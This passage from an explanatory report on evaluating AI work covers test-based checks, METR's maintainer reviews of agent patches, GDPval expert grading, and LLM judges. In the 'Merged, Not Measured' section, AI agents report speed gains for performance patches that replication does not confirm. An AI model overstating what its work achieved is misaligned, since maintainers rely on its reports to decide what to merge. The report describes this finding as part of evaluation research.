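Real outputs are longer, which reduces the effect, but overlap still matches human ratings only loosely. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, a review of medical uses, collected rank correlations between BLEU and people's ratings. The correlation was 0.41 for the quality of the conclusions in reports on PET scans. For summaries of clinical text, it was 0.23 for completeness, 0.13 for correctness and 0.08 for conciseness. Results vary even in translation, the task BLEU was designed for. In *Open Machine Translation for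 Esperanto* (2026), BLEU ranked translations from Spanish into Esperanto hardly better than chance, though it did moderately well in the other direction. Newer measures that use trained language models agreed with people much better in both directions.

### Rules that a program can verify

Other checks need no reference answer. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues at Google published IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts containing 25 kinds of instruction that a program can verify, such as "write more than 400 words" or "mention this keyword at least three times". The score is the share of instructions followed, or the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. Because a model might add a harmless opening line such as "Sure, here is your memo", IFEval also has a looser version of each check, which is repeated with the first or last line removed.

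An automatic format check can test whether a memo has a heading for each required section, or whether a data file has the right columns. A citation check can look up each case a memo cites and search the judgment for any sentence the memo quotes. For code, a program called a linter finds violations of a project's formatting rules and some common mistakes.

### Unit tests

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. One task in the METR research described below was to write a function that returns part of a text without splitting an emoji. One of its 26 tests checked that taking "hello" from position 0 to position 3 gives "hel". Programmers can write this function in different ways and still pass, so unit tests suit open-ended tasks better than word overlap does.

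Automatic tests give false positives when they cover too few cases. According to the survey *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), researchers added tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and found 345 patches that the original tests had wrongly passed. In another experiment the survey describes, stricter tests of the same programs cut the pass rates of 26 models by up to 29% and changed their ranking.

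Tests can also be too strict. A developer's test for one particular fix may look for a function name or error message that the task description never mentions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers then reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34% of the benchmark, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. The faults included strict tests, loose tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80%, so they must have passed some broken tasks, since solving every sound one would have given them only about 70%.

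| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Missing terms and names | Contradictions; good answers in other words |
| Length and format rules | Overlong memos, missing sections | Whether the sections contain anything useful |
| Citation lookup | Invented cases, altered quotations | A real case that does not support the point |
| Linter | Untidy code, some common mistakes | A confusing design |
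| Unit test | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Wrong results on other inputs; code that is hard to maintain |

### Adding checks together

Developers often combine several checks in a weighted sum. A law firm could give a memo 0.4 points if every cited case exists, 0.3 if it has all the required sections, and 0.3 if it fits on two pages. The bad bakery memo, which relies on a real case about the sale of a business, would score 1.0. A much better memo that ran one line onto a third page would score 0.7. More checks of the same kind would not help, because none of them evaluates the argument.

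Adding up the results of separate checks works better when the checks cover more of what reviewers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 coding tasks from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, spent more than 40 hours on each task. The grading software runs unit tests and a linter, and limits which files a patch may change and by how much. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there has not caught the fault. An LLM judge grades readability and design. Each criterion has a weight, but some are "blockers", and a patch that fails any of these scores zero.

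### METR's review of 18 software issues

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice studied how much tests alone miss. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR graded the agent's patches with tests the agent never saw, which the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

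METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and looked for five kinds of failure. They counted a patch as ready to merge into the project only if it had none of these failures, and no patch qualified.

| Kind of failure | 4 patches that passed the tests | 11 patches that failed them |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
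| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

The tests caught the faults they were designed to catch fairly well, as the first row shows. In the other four rows, patches that passed had nearly the same faults as patches that failed. Every patch had at least three of the five failures. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took.

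These numbers are small. Even if half of all test-passing patches were ready to merge, four chosen at random would all fall short about one time in 16. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the two projects, and they knew an AI system had written the patches. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, which many private projects would not apply.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

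METR's second study, from March 2026, dealt with several of these problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects that people had screened for unfair tests. METR hired four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

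The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would in their normal work, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them who wrote each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would have rejected. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected valid patches for only one issue, so false negatives seem to be rare on this benchmark.

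Averaged over the five models, the share of patches that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness towards human patches, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, so fussy reviewers alone can't explain the gap. METR found a very similar result with a softer standard, which counted a patch as acceptable if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

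The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest is harder for AI agents or that maintainer is a stricter reviewer.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. These estimates are rougher than the gap in acceptance rates because most of the issues take people similar amounts of time.

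### What the adjustment assumes

The 68% matters because it suggests that maintainers sometimes reject good work. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is

34% / 68% = 50%

The automatic score needs no such change, because all the human patches passed the tests.

To see what this assumes, let q be the share of a model's patches that deserve to be merged. Let a be the chance that a maintainer accepts a deserving patch, and b the chance that a maintainer accepts an undeserving one. Then

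share accepted = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Dividing by 68% gives the right q only if a is 0.68 and b is 0. Both are open to doubt.

Maintainers who sometimes reject good patches by mistake presumably also accept some bad ones. If they accept 10% of bad patches, then for a model with 34% of its patches accepted, the estimated share of good patches is 41%, instead of the 50% estimated by assuming they accept no bad ones.

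Some of the 47 human patches may also no longer have deserved to be merged, because a project's standards can rise over the years. Rejecting those patches was correct. If only 85% of the human patches met today's standards, the maintainers accepted deserving patches 80% of the time (0.68 / 0.85 = 0.80), and q is 0.34 / 0.80, or about 0.43.

Maintainers may also treat the two groups of patches differently, which would move q in the opposite direction. They might have remembered some of the human patches, and METR acknowledges that they could have guessed from the style which ones were AI-written. If so, they may have judged those more strictly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked software practitioners whether they would accept a change without further explanation once it had passed its automatic checks. For a change that only added tests, 79.5% said they probably would if a person had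 written it, compared with 61.5% if an AI system had. If the maintainers accepted only 55% of the deserving AI patches, q would be 0.62.

Finally, 47 patches are a small sample. With the usual margin of error, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score in the example could be from 62% down to 42%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

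So "half" is a rough figure. It is much more certain that a gap exists, because that does not depend on the adjustment. Maintainers accepted a smaller share of the AI patches than of the human patches, although all of them had passed the same tests.

### Limits of the study and newer evidence

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems.

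Because the issues were old, the maintainers also had to review the patches without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches themselves, which favoured the agents.

The evidence on progress over time is weak. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate on the tests, but the standard error was 5.5. When only the best models of their time were included, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post, argued that acceptance had not risen at all since early 2025. It fitted several lines to METR's five acceptance rates, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its rate from the others. A flat line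 had a lower squared error (0.0100) than a rising one (0.0129). But with only five points, a single model can change the result, so the comparison doesn't show that models had stopped improving. The post is right that nobody had then measured acceptance as carefully for newer models.

Much stronger models have appeared since, and later studies address narrower or different questions. *SecProbe* (2026) graded AI-written repairs of security flaws. Of 100 patches that passed the tests, a security expert judged 8 incomplete. That gap is far smaller than METR's, but the expert judged only completeness, not style. The expert also saw only the patches on which two automatic ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100, so other patches may have been incomplete too.

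Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the open-source data project Apache DataFusion, describes the large number of AI-written patches it receives in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. Lamb still sees a lot of code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or removes a symptom and leaves the cause. No unit test for the patch would reveal either fault. This is one maintainer's impression and gives no rate, but it suggests that the problem METR measured had not gone away by December 2026.

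Counting how many AI patches real projects merge may be simpler than arranging special reviews, but projects reject patches for many reasons other than quality. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at patches that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. The maintainers closed most of them without comment, and in some cases the only reason they gave was that the patch looked AI-generated. An arranged review that hides authorship is less realistic, but its results are much easier to interpret.

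### Which standard is right

METR's studies show that passing the tests is different from being acceptable to a maintainer, and that the difference was large for the agents of 2025. A 60% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that an agent solves 60% of real issues. The studies can't show that the maintainers' standard is the right one, because they include no third measurement, such as how many faults each patch caused over the following year.

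One FrontierCode task shows how hard it can be to judge a patch that produces the right output. The agent had to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and an older command for the rest. The program's output was correct, but the patch failed because the lines would end up in different places if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings. That is a good reason for a maintainer who expects to look after the program for ten years to object, but it doesn't matter to someone who needs the program only once.

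The same applies to legal work. A partner may send back a memo because it doesn't follow the firm's house style, which the bakery owner would never notice. It helps to know whose needs a reviewer represents before comparing a check with that reviewer. METR raises the possibility that conventions about documentation and formatting will matter less if AI systems do most of the maintenance, though it thinks this is somewhat unlikely.

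### When the check is the better grader

For some questions, a program is more accurate than a person. Counting the words in a memo by eye is unreliable, as is trusting a lawyer's memory on whether a case exists. A reader can also easily misjudge whether code runs faster than before.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-written patches meant to speed up software. In one case, the agent reported that its patch had cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. The maintainers approved and merged it within about an hour, and none reported repeating the measurement. When Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged patches themselves, they found that reviewers had approved some that didn't deliver the promised gain. Eighteen delivered it, three fell short, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program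 did on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

The reviewers may have been right about the rejected patches. Qi and colleagues managed to run 23 of them, and only six worked as described, though these runs were a rough pilot. The project's earlier experience with AI agents was the best predictor of acceptance, ahead of every feature they coded from the patches' content or tests.

An automatic check grades better than a human reviewer when the question has a factual answer and a program can measure it directly. For example, a timing test directly measures how fast code runs. Word overlap only approximates similarity in meaning, so a good reader will judge that more accurately.

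### Checks as a first filter

Most organisations that can afford expert review first run automatic checks to remove work with obvious faults, then have people review the rest. The case for doing this has become stronger because AI systems can produce patches much faster than people can review them. At DataFusion, the number of patches awaiting a decision rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted 12 in under three hours.

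If a project receives 100 patches, 30 of which deserve to be merged, and its tests reject 40, including one of the good ones, reviewers have 60 left to read. Of those, 29 are good, which is nearly half instead of 30%. At 20 minutes a patch, the tests save more than 13 hours of reviewing, but the project loses one good patch.

But suppose the tests require a function name that the task never mentioned, and 15 of the 40 rejected patches are good. The project then loses half of its good patches, and nobody notices because no reviewer sees them. A loose filter does less harm because reviewers can still catch the bad patches it lets through. It therefore makes sense to filter only on faults that would rule out any patch, such as code that doesn't compile, and to leave debatable matters to the reviewers.

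The project should also have someone review a random sample of the rejected work from time to time. METR did a small check of this kind on 31 failed patches, although it did not choose them at random.

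## How expert review is run and how far experts agree

The maintainers in METR's second study accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. Expert review also has errors, and their size depends partly on how the review is run. If the law firm wants employment lawyers to grade 40 memos, 20 from each of two AI systems, it has to decide whom to hire, what to tell the lawyers about each memo, what order they should read the memos in, and what to do when they disagree.

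*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, with 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. The main results come from 220 of these tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. A grader from the same occupation received the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by AI models and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

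### Choosing reviewers and hiding the author

A reviewer from the wrong field can miss serious errors. A tax lawyer, for example, may not notice that the bakery memo relies on a case about the sale of a business. The firm should hire employment lawyers and test them on a few memos with known faults, because a good CV does not show that someone grades carefully. GDPval's experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues add that applicants went through an AI-assisted interview, graders also answered a questionnaire about their occupation, and the project accepted only about 10% of applicants.

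Reviewers should also not know who wrote a memo, a practice called blinding, because they may otherwise grade what they expected to read. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how expectations affected 162 people who used a chatbot for three tasks, such as drafting a message to a recruiter. Each person first saw a page describing the model, but for two thirds of them the page described a better or worse model than the one they were about to use.

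People who expected a better model rated it higher from the start. The gap narrowed once they had worked with it, but it did not close. The quality of what they produced depended on the model they really had, with no clear effect from the description. Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings, using two rating scales:

| Predictor | Correlation with change in usefulness rating | Correlation with change in intelligence rating |
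|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work produced | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The raters were crowd workers judging a tool they had just used, so the effect may be smaller for experts grading a finished document. The figure in the first row may also be too low, because GPT-5 scored the quality of the work and its scores correlated only about 0.3 with people's scores. That would make any real relation look weaker. Even so, blinding takes little effort, and the study is a good reason to use it.

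Complete blinding is difficult, though. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names, but graders may still have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers didn't change the style because they wanted graders to see the work as the models had produced it. The law firm could test its blinding by asking reviewers, after they finish grading, to guess which system wrote each memo. The blinding failed if their guesses are much better than chance.

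### When a reviewer's standard moves

A reviewer can drift, becoming stricter or more lenient while working without noticing. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight reports from a weekend competition on AI safety, seven of them in one evening. Schipper scored each report from 1 to 5 on three dimensions, then ran a short script that compared the first four reports with the last four.

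| | First four reports | Last four reports | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 2.50 | 3.00 | +0.50 |
| Method | 2.25 | 2.50 | +0.25 |
| Presentation | 2.50 | 3.25 | +0.75 |

This is a single case with one judge and eight reports, and the last four reports may have been better written. Schipper reread the first four and decided that two of the readings were too harsh. That suggests some of the change was drift, although someone who has just seen a warning about harsh early scores is likely to find harsh scores when rereading.

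Before starting, Schipper copied the competition's rubric word for word, because a judge who paraphrases a rubric ends up scoring against the paraphrase. Schipper also decided to write one sentence per report saying what earned the score and what held it back, so that a later report with the same score could be compared with that sentence instead of with a memory. The script could only report a change, not correct the scores. This was wise because an automatic correction would have penalised the later reports if they really were better.

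Drift does the most damage when a grader reads the work in the same groups the firm wants to compare. If a lawyer grades all 20 memos from one system and then all 20 from the other, growing leniency will make the second system look better. Random order spreads the leniency over both. GDPval did not randomise its items, according to the later version of the paper. This probably matters less than it would for separate scores, because GDPval's graders made comparisons, and a more lenient grader is more lenient towards both sides.

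To measure drift, the firm can give each lawyer a few memos to grade twice, some days apart, without saying that they are repeats. A consistent rise in the grades shows that the lawyer has become more lenient. Comparing grades between the two halves of a pile cannot show this, because the halves contain different memos.

### Scoring alone, then settling differences

Each lawyer should record a grade before hearing anyone else's opinion. If a senior partner speaks first, the others may follow, and three grades then contain little more information than one. Discussion also raises agreement, so a published agreement figure should come from the scores reviewers gave independently.

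Having several people grade everything is expensive. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of AI answers to German tax law exams, three evaluators divided the statements among themselves, except for 20, about a fifth of the total, which all three graded. This overlap allows a rough estimate of agreement if the shared items are typical. But the researchers favored statements with middling automatic scores, which are probably harder to grade than most, so agreement on them may be lower than it would be on the exam as a whole.

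Reviewers should also write down their reasons. Doing so discourages careless verdicts and helps the firm tell whether a disagreement comes from an overlooked passage, an unclear criterion, or a difference in values. Reasons can also help identify a model's weaknesses. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted their graders' explanations by type and found that when experts preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions.

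The last step is adjudication, a fixed way of settling disagreements. The two lawyers might read each other's reasons and revise their grades, with a third lawyer deciding if they still differ. This works well when a lawyer has made an error. If the criterion was unclear, the firm should reword it and regrade every memo against the new wording. But an adjudicator should not force a single answer when the lawyers differ in their values. The firm should always keep the original grades, because the final grades don't show how far apart the lawyers were.

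GDPval used several graders per output and pooled their verdicts into a win rate. In a follow-up, Patwardhan and colleagues showed how much a single verdict can depend on the grader. They took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts in the same occupation how bad its work was. The new experts judged GPT-5's work better than the human's in 23% of the ratings, bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker in the rest.

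### What 70.8% agreement means

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same output,

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

The result is 1 if they gave the same verdict, 0 if they preferred opposite sides, and 0.5 if only one of them called it a tie. Because of this half credit, the average is not quite an agreement rate in the usual sense.

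Experts' average agreement with each other was 70.8%. OpenAI also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5 and gave it the request, both pieces of work and a rubric written by experts. Its agreement with the experts was 65.7%. Both figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not grade reliably, for instance because it had no internet access.

A gap of five points sounds small, but chance alone produces much of the agreement. If two graders pick a side by tossing a coin and never call a tie, they agree half the time. If each picks one of the three verdicts at random, there are nine equally likely combinations. Three of them match, four differ by half a point, and two are opposites:

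chance agreement = 3/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 0.5 + 2/9 × 0 = 5/9, or about 56%

The experts' agreement was therefore 15 to 21 points above chance, and the automatic grader's was 10 to 16 points above. The grader's agreement rate was 93% of the experts' rate, but its margin above chance was only two thirds to three quarters of theirs.

The agreement expected by chance also depends on the model being tested. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, which Patwardhan and colleagues explain by saying that weak work is easier to tell from a professional's. That is plausible, but graders are also more likely to agree by chance when a model rarely wins. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. If there were no ties, two graders who ignored the work and picked the professional's at random 87.5% of the time would agree on 78% of cases. For GPT-5, which won 39%, the same calculation gives 52%.

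The automatic grader agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's more capable models. Its agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on work from other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for a grader meant to compare companies, because it does not affect them all equally. OpenAI still recommended human experts and called the automatic grader experimental.

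### What has followed GDPval

Grading one model took 1,980 comparisons, because each of the 220 tasks had three outputs and each output had three graders. At more than an hour each, these comparisons took about 2,000 hours or more of expert time, so it isn't surprising that most later work on these tasks has used automatic graders.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version called GDPval-AA. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the first version, and a panel of three replaced it in June 2026. The revised version reports Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate strength from wins and losses, and places the human experts' work at about 1000. A model rated above 1000 therefore beats the experts as judged by other language models, which is a weaker result than winning over human graders. By October 2026,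 Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed GDPval-AA among its additional tests, outside the main index.

GDPval's tasks may also have become too easy for a rubric to separate the best models. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on a benchmark of professional tasks, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon earned 88% of the weighted rubric points on GDPval. The model did just as well without its tool for viewing images, although many of the tasks involve slides and PDFs. OpenAI, which created GDPval, has turned to other kinds of work in *LifeVal*, which covers everyday tasks such as finding childcare.

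### Experts agree more about details than about overall quality

Singh and colleagues also used GDPval's formula on their own benchmark and got a very different result. Three experts, who did not know which model had produced the work, marked the criteria of 50 tasks as met or unmet. They agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. The automatic grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. The agreement expected by chance was 57.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.91.

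Experts in GDPval had to decide which of two pieces of work was better, weighing accuracy against layout and relevance. In MKA, each criterion states the value or property that the work should have, so experts mostly had to look for it. Their near-perfect agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but not that they would prefer to receive the work with the most points. The researchers also left out low-weight criteria, so the same agreement may not hold for the whole rubric.

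Most other studies have found levels of agreement in between. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), three experts rated the steps an AI agent took to answer questions about maps as good, partial or poor. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management, and agreed only moderately even after several rounds of practice. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared percentage scores for answers to business cases. The scores varied widely, partly because graders used different rubrics. The lowest agreement figure comes from *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot in which people classified the outcomes of research questions.

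| Study | Measure | Experts with each other | Automatic grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | GDPval formula, single criteria | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | GDPval formula, whole pieces of work | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Cohen's kappa | 0.45 to 0.64 | similar |
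| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |
| *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* | Kappa | 0.17 | no reliable agreement |

The rows use different measures, so only the last two columns of each row can be compared directly. In several rows the automatic grader does about as well as an expert, and in one it does slightly better. Many researchers would take this to mean that the grader cannot improve any further.

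### Why expert agreement is not a ceiling

An automatic grader can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. GPT-4.1 did so with physicians on HealthBench, and simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Singh and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the agreement between experts a "ceiling" for their automatic grader. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* makes the same mistake when it says that its low figure for agreement between experts "caps everything".

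Suppose that on every comparison, 82% of experts would prefer one piece of work and 18% the other, and that they decide independently. Two experts agree if both take the majority view or both take the minority view:

0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.70

This is close to the 70.8% in GDPval. But a judge that always gave the majority view would agree with each expert 82% of the time. That is more often than two experts agree with each other, because the judge never departs from the majority.

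The 82% applies if experts are equally likely to disagree on every comparison. At the other extreme, all experts might agree on 42% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest. Pairs of experts would then agree on the 42% plus half of the other 58%, or 71%. A judge could not exceed 71% either, because when the experts split evenly, it agrees with half of them whichever side it picks. If we ignore ties, the highest possible agreement in GDPval is therefore between 71% and 82%. The automatic grader was 5 to 16 points below that limit, depending on how the experts' disagreement was spread over the comparisons.

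Real data show the same effect. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders, by an average of 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha.

In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), four human coders and a language model gave numerical scores for how far various work tasks consist of execution. The model's scores correlated 0.81 with the mean of the four coders' scores. Individual coders' scores correlated only 0.54 to 0.67 with the consensus.

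Even a perfect judge can correlate with a noisy score only up to the square root of that score's reliability, but this limit is higher than the correlation between two experts' scores. The four coders' mean score had a reliability of 0.788, so the limit was √0.788, or 0.89. If single experts' scores have a reliability of 0.5, two experts will correlate at about 0.5, but a perfect judge could correlate with either at 0.71.

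*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) used another bound, the average correlation between one person's ratings and the combined ratings. The researchers warned that models might exceed it because it was only an estimate. A model can also exceed it on merit, when its ratings scatter less than one person's.

### Agreement and accuracy

A judge that agrees with the majority more than any expert does is not necessarily more accurate than the experts, because the majority can be wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's agreement with combined human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy if one condition holds. When the combined label is wrong, the model must be more likely to give the right answer than the same wrong one.

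To see why the condition matters, suppose a panel of experts answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 90 right. Both judges below answer 80 of those 90 correctly and differ only on the 10 that the panel got wrong.

| | Right where the panel is wrong | Repeats the panel's error | Agreement with panel | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with independent errors | 6 | 4 | 84% | 86% |
| Judge that shares the panel's bias | 2 | 8 | 88% | 82% |

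The second judge agrees more with the panel but is less accurate, so someone who has only the panel's labels would choose the less accurate judge. The condition is most doubtful for judges that have learned from human grades, because they may have learned the graders' mistakes too. The condition also requires a true answer, and there may not be one when the choice is between two defensible memos.

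A model that agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other is not necessarily interchangeable with them. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* found this level of agreement and concludes that automatic rating is a scalable alternative to human rating, which may be right for its purposes. But if experts' errors vary randomly and the model always makes the same error, averaging over thousands of conversations would largely cancel the experts' errors but not the model's.

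In the astronomy pilot, the two strongest language models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, more than three times the 0.17 among humans. The models may have applied the definitions more carefully than people did, or they may have learned the same tendencies from similar training data. We can't tell from the labels which explanation is right.

### Averaging reviewers

Scattered errors cancel when several people grade the same work. Statisticians call the formula for this, which the first section applied to 17 law professors, the Spearman-Brown formula. For the mean of three reviewers who each have a reliability of 0.5, it gives

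3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75

Two reviewers would reach 0.67 and five would reach 0.83, so each additional reviewer helps less. Turned round, the formula gives the number of reviewers, each with reliability r, that a target reliability R requires:

reviewers needed = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

A reliability of 0.9 would take nine of these reviewers, three times as many as 0.75. The four coders in *Execution and Evaluation* are a realistic example. The formula implies that a single coder had a reliability of about 0.48, and averaging four raised it to 0.79. Averaging can also help when agreement is low. If we treat the astronomy pilot's kappa of 0.17 as a rough reliability, the mean of 15 readers would reach 0.75. But 15 readers may not be worth paying for, and rewriting the definitions might help more.

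The firm should first decide what it will use the grades for. To compare two AI systems, it is often better to have one lawyer grade each of 60 memos than to have three lawyers grade the same 20, because grades vary between memos as well as between lawyers. To decide whether a particular memo can go to a client, the firm needs more lawyers to review that memo, since only this can average out the errors one lawyer makes on a bad day.

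Averaging works only on errors that differ between reviewers. Suppose that each grade is made up as follows:

grade = quality of the memo + shared bias + the reviewer's own error

Averaging scores from more lawyers reduces their random errors but not a bias they all share. If every lawyer gives 4 extra points out of 100 for a polished layout, the mean also includes those 4 points, however many lawyers are averaged. A random error of typically 6 points for one lawyer falls to about 2 for the mean of nine (6 / √9), so the shared bias goes from smaller than the random error to twice as large. Agreement figures would not reveal the bias, because a shared preference for polish makes lawyers agree with each other more.

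GDPval may contain a bias of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) argues that neat formatting raised the models' win rates, and that their advantage disappeared in plain text. More than 80% of the pieces of work were PDFs, spreadsheets or other formatted files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in their test, excelled at layout, while GPT-5 did better on plain text. However, they point out that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the file format may not be the cause. Good layout is also part of some jobs, such as preparing slides for a board meeting.

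Adding more graders from the same occupation would not show whether they share a bias. The law firm could test its own reviewers by giving half of them a memo in a polished template and the other half the same text in a plain one. If the polished version gets higher grades for legal reasoning, the lawyers share a bias toward polished formatting, and the firm should put every memo into the same template before grading.

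## How language models apply rubrics, tested against human labels

Grading 40 memos on 30 criteria each takes 1,200 verdicts, and few law firms would pay employment lawyers to give them all. A language model can produce them in minutes. Whether a firm can trust those verdicts depends on how it sets up the model as a judge and how well similar judges have matched human labels on similar work.

### One judgment, step by step

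Suppose the firm wants an LLM judge to decide whether the bakery memo "presents the strongest argument for the other side and answers it". A program first assembles a prompt, which usually contains grading instructions, the client's request, the memo, the criterion and the permitted answers, such as "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess". It may also contain a model memo or a few graded examples. Unless the judge can look things up, it can use only this text and its training. To check whether a cited case supports a point, it needs the text of the case.

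Most setups ask for reasons before the verdict. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so reasons that come first can influence the verdict rather than just justify it. The firm can also require the judge to quote the passage that meets the criterion, and a program can check that the memo contains it. This catches invented passages, but not a real passage that fails to answer the other side's argument. It is also little help with an "unmet" verdict, which may have no passage to quote.

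The program then extracts the verdict from the reply, a step called parsing. This is easy if the judge has to fill in a field that accepts only the permitted answers, but searching free text for the word "met" is risky because "unmet" contains it. If a reply has no usable verdict, for instance because the model reached its length limit, the program should try again or record the verdict as missing, not as "unmet".

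The judge may give a different verdict on a second run. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, twice on 82 items, and the verdicts matched on 71. The firm can run each judgment several times and take the majority verdict. Finally, the program combines the verdicts using the rubric's weights and penalties, because the judge might get the sum wrong.

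### From MT-Bench to single criteria

In MT-Bench, the best-known early test of LLM judges, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues collected chatbots' answers to 80 questions in 2023 and asked people which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with them more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This was good evidence that a model could predict which chatbot answers people would like, but much weaker evidence that it could tell whether a long report meets a particular requirement.

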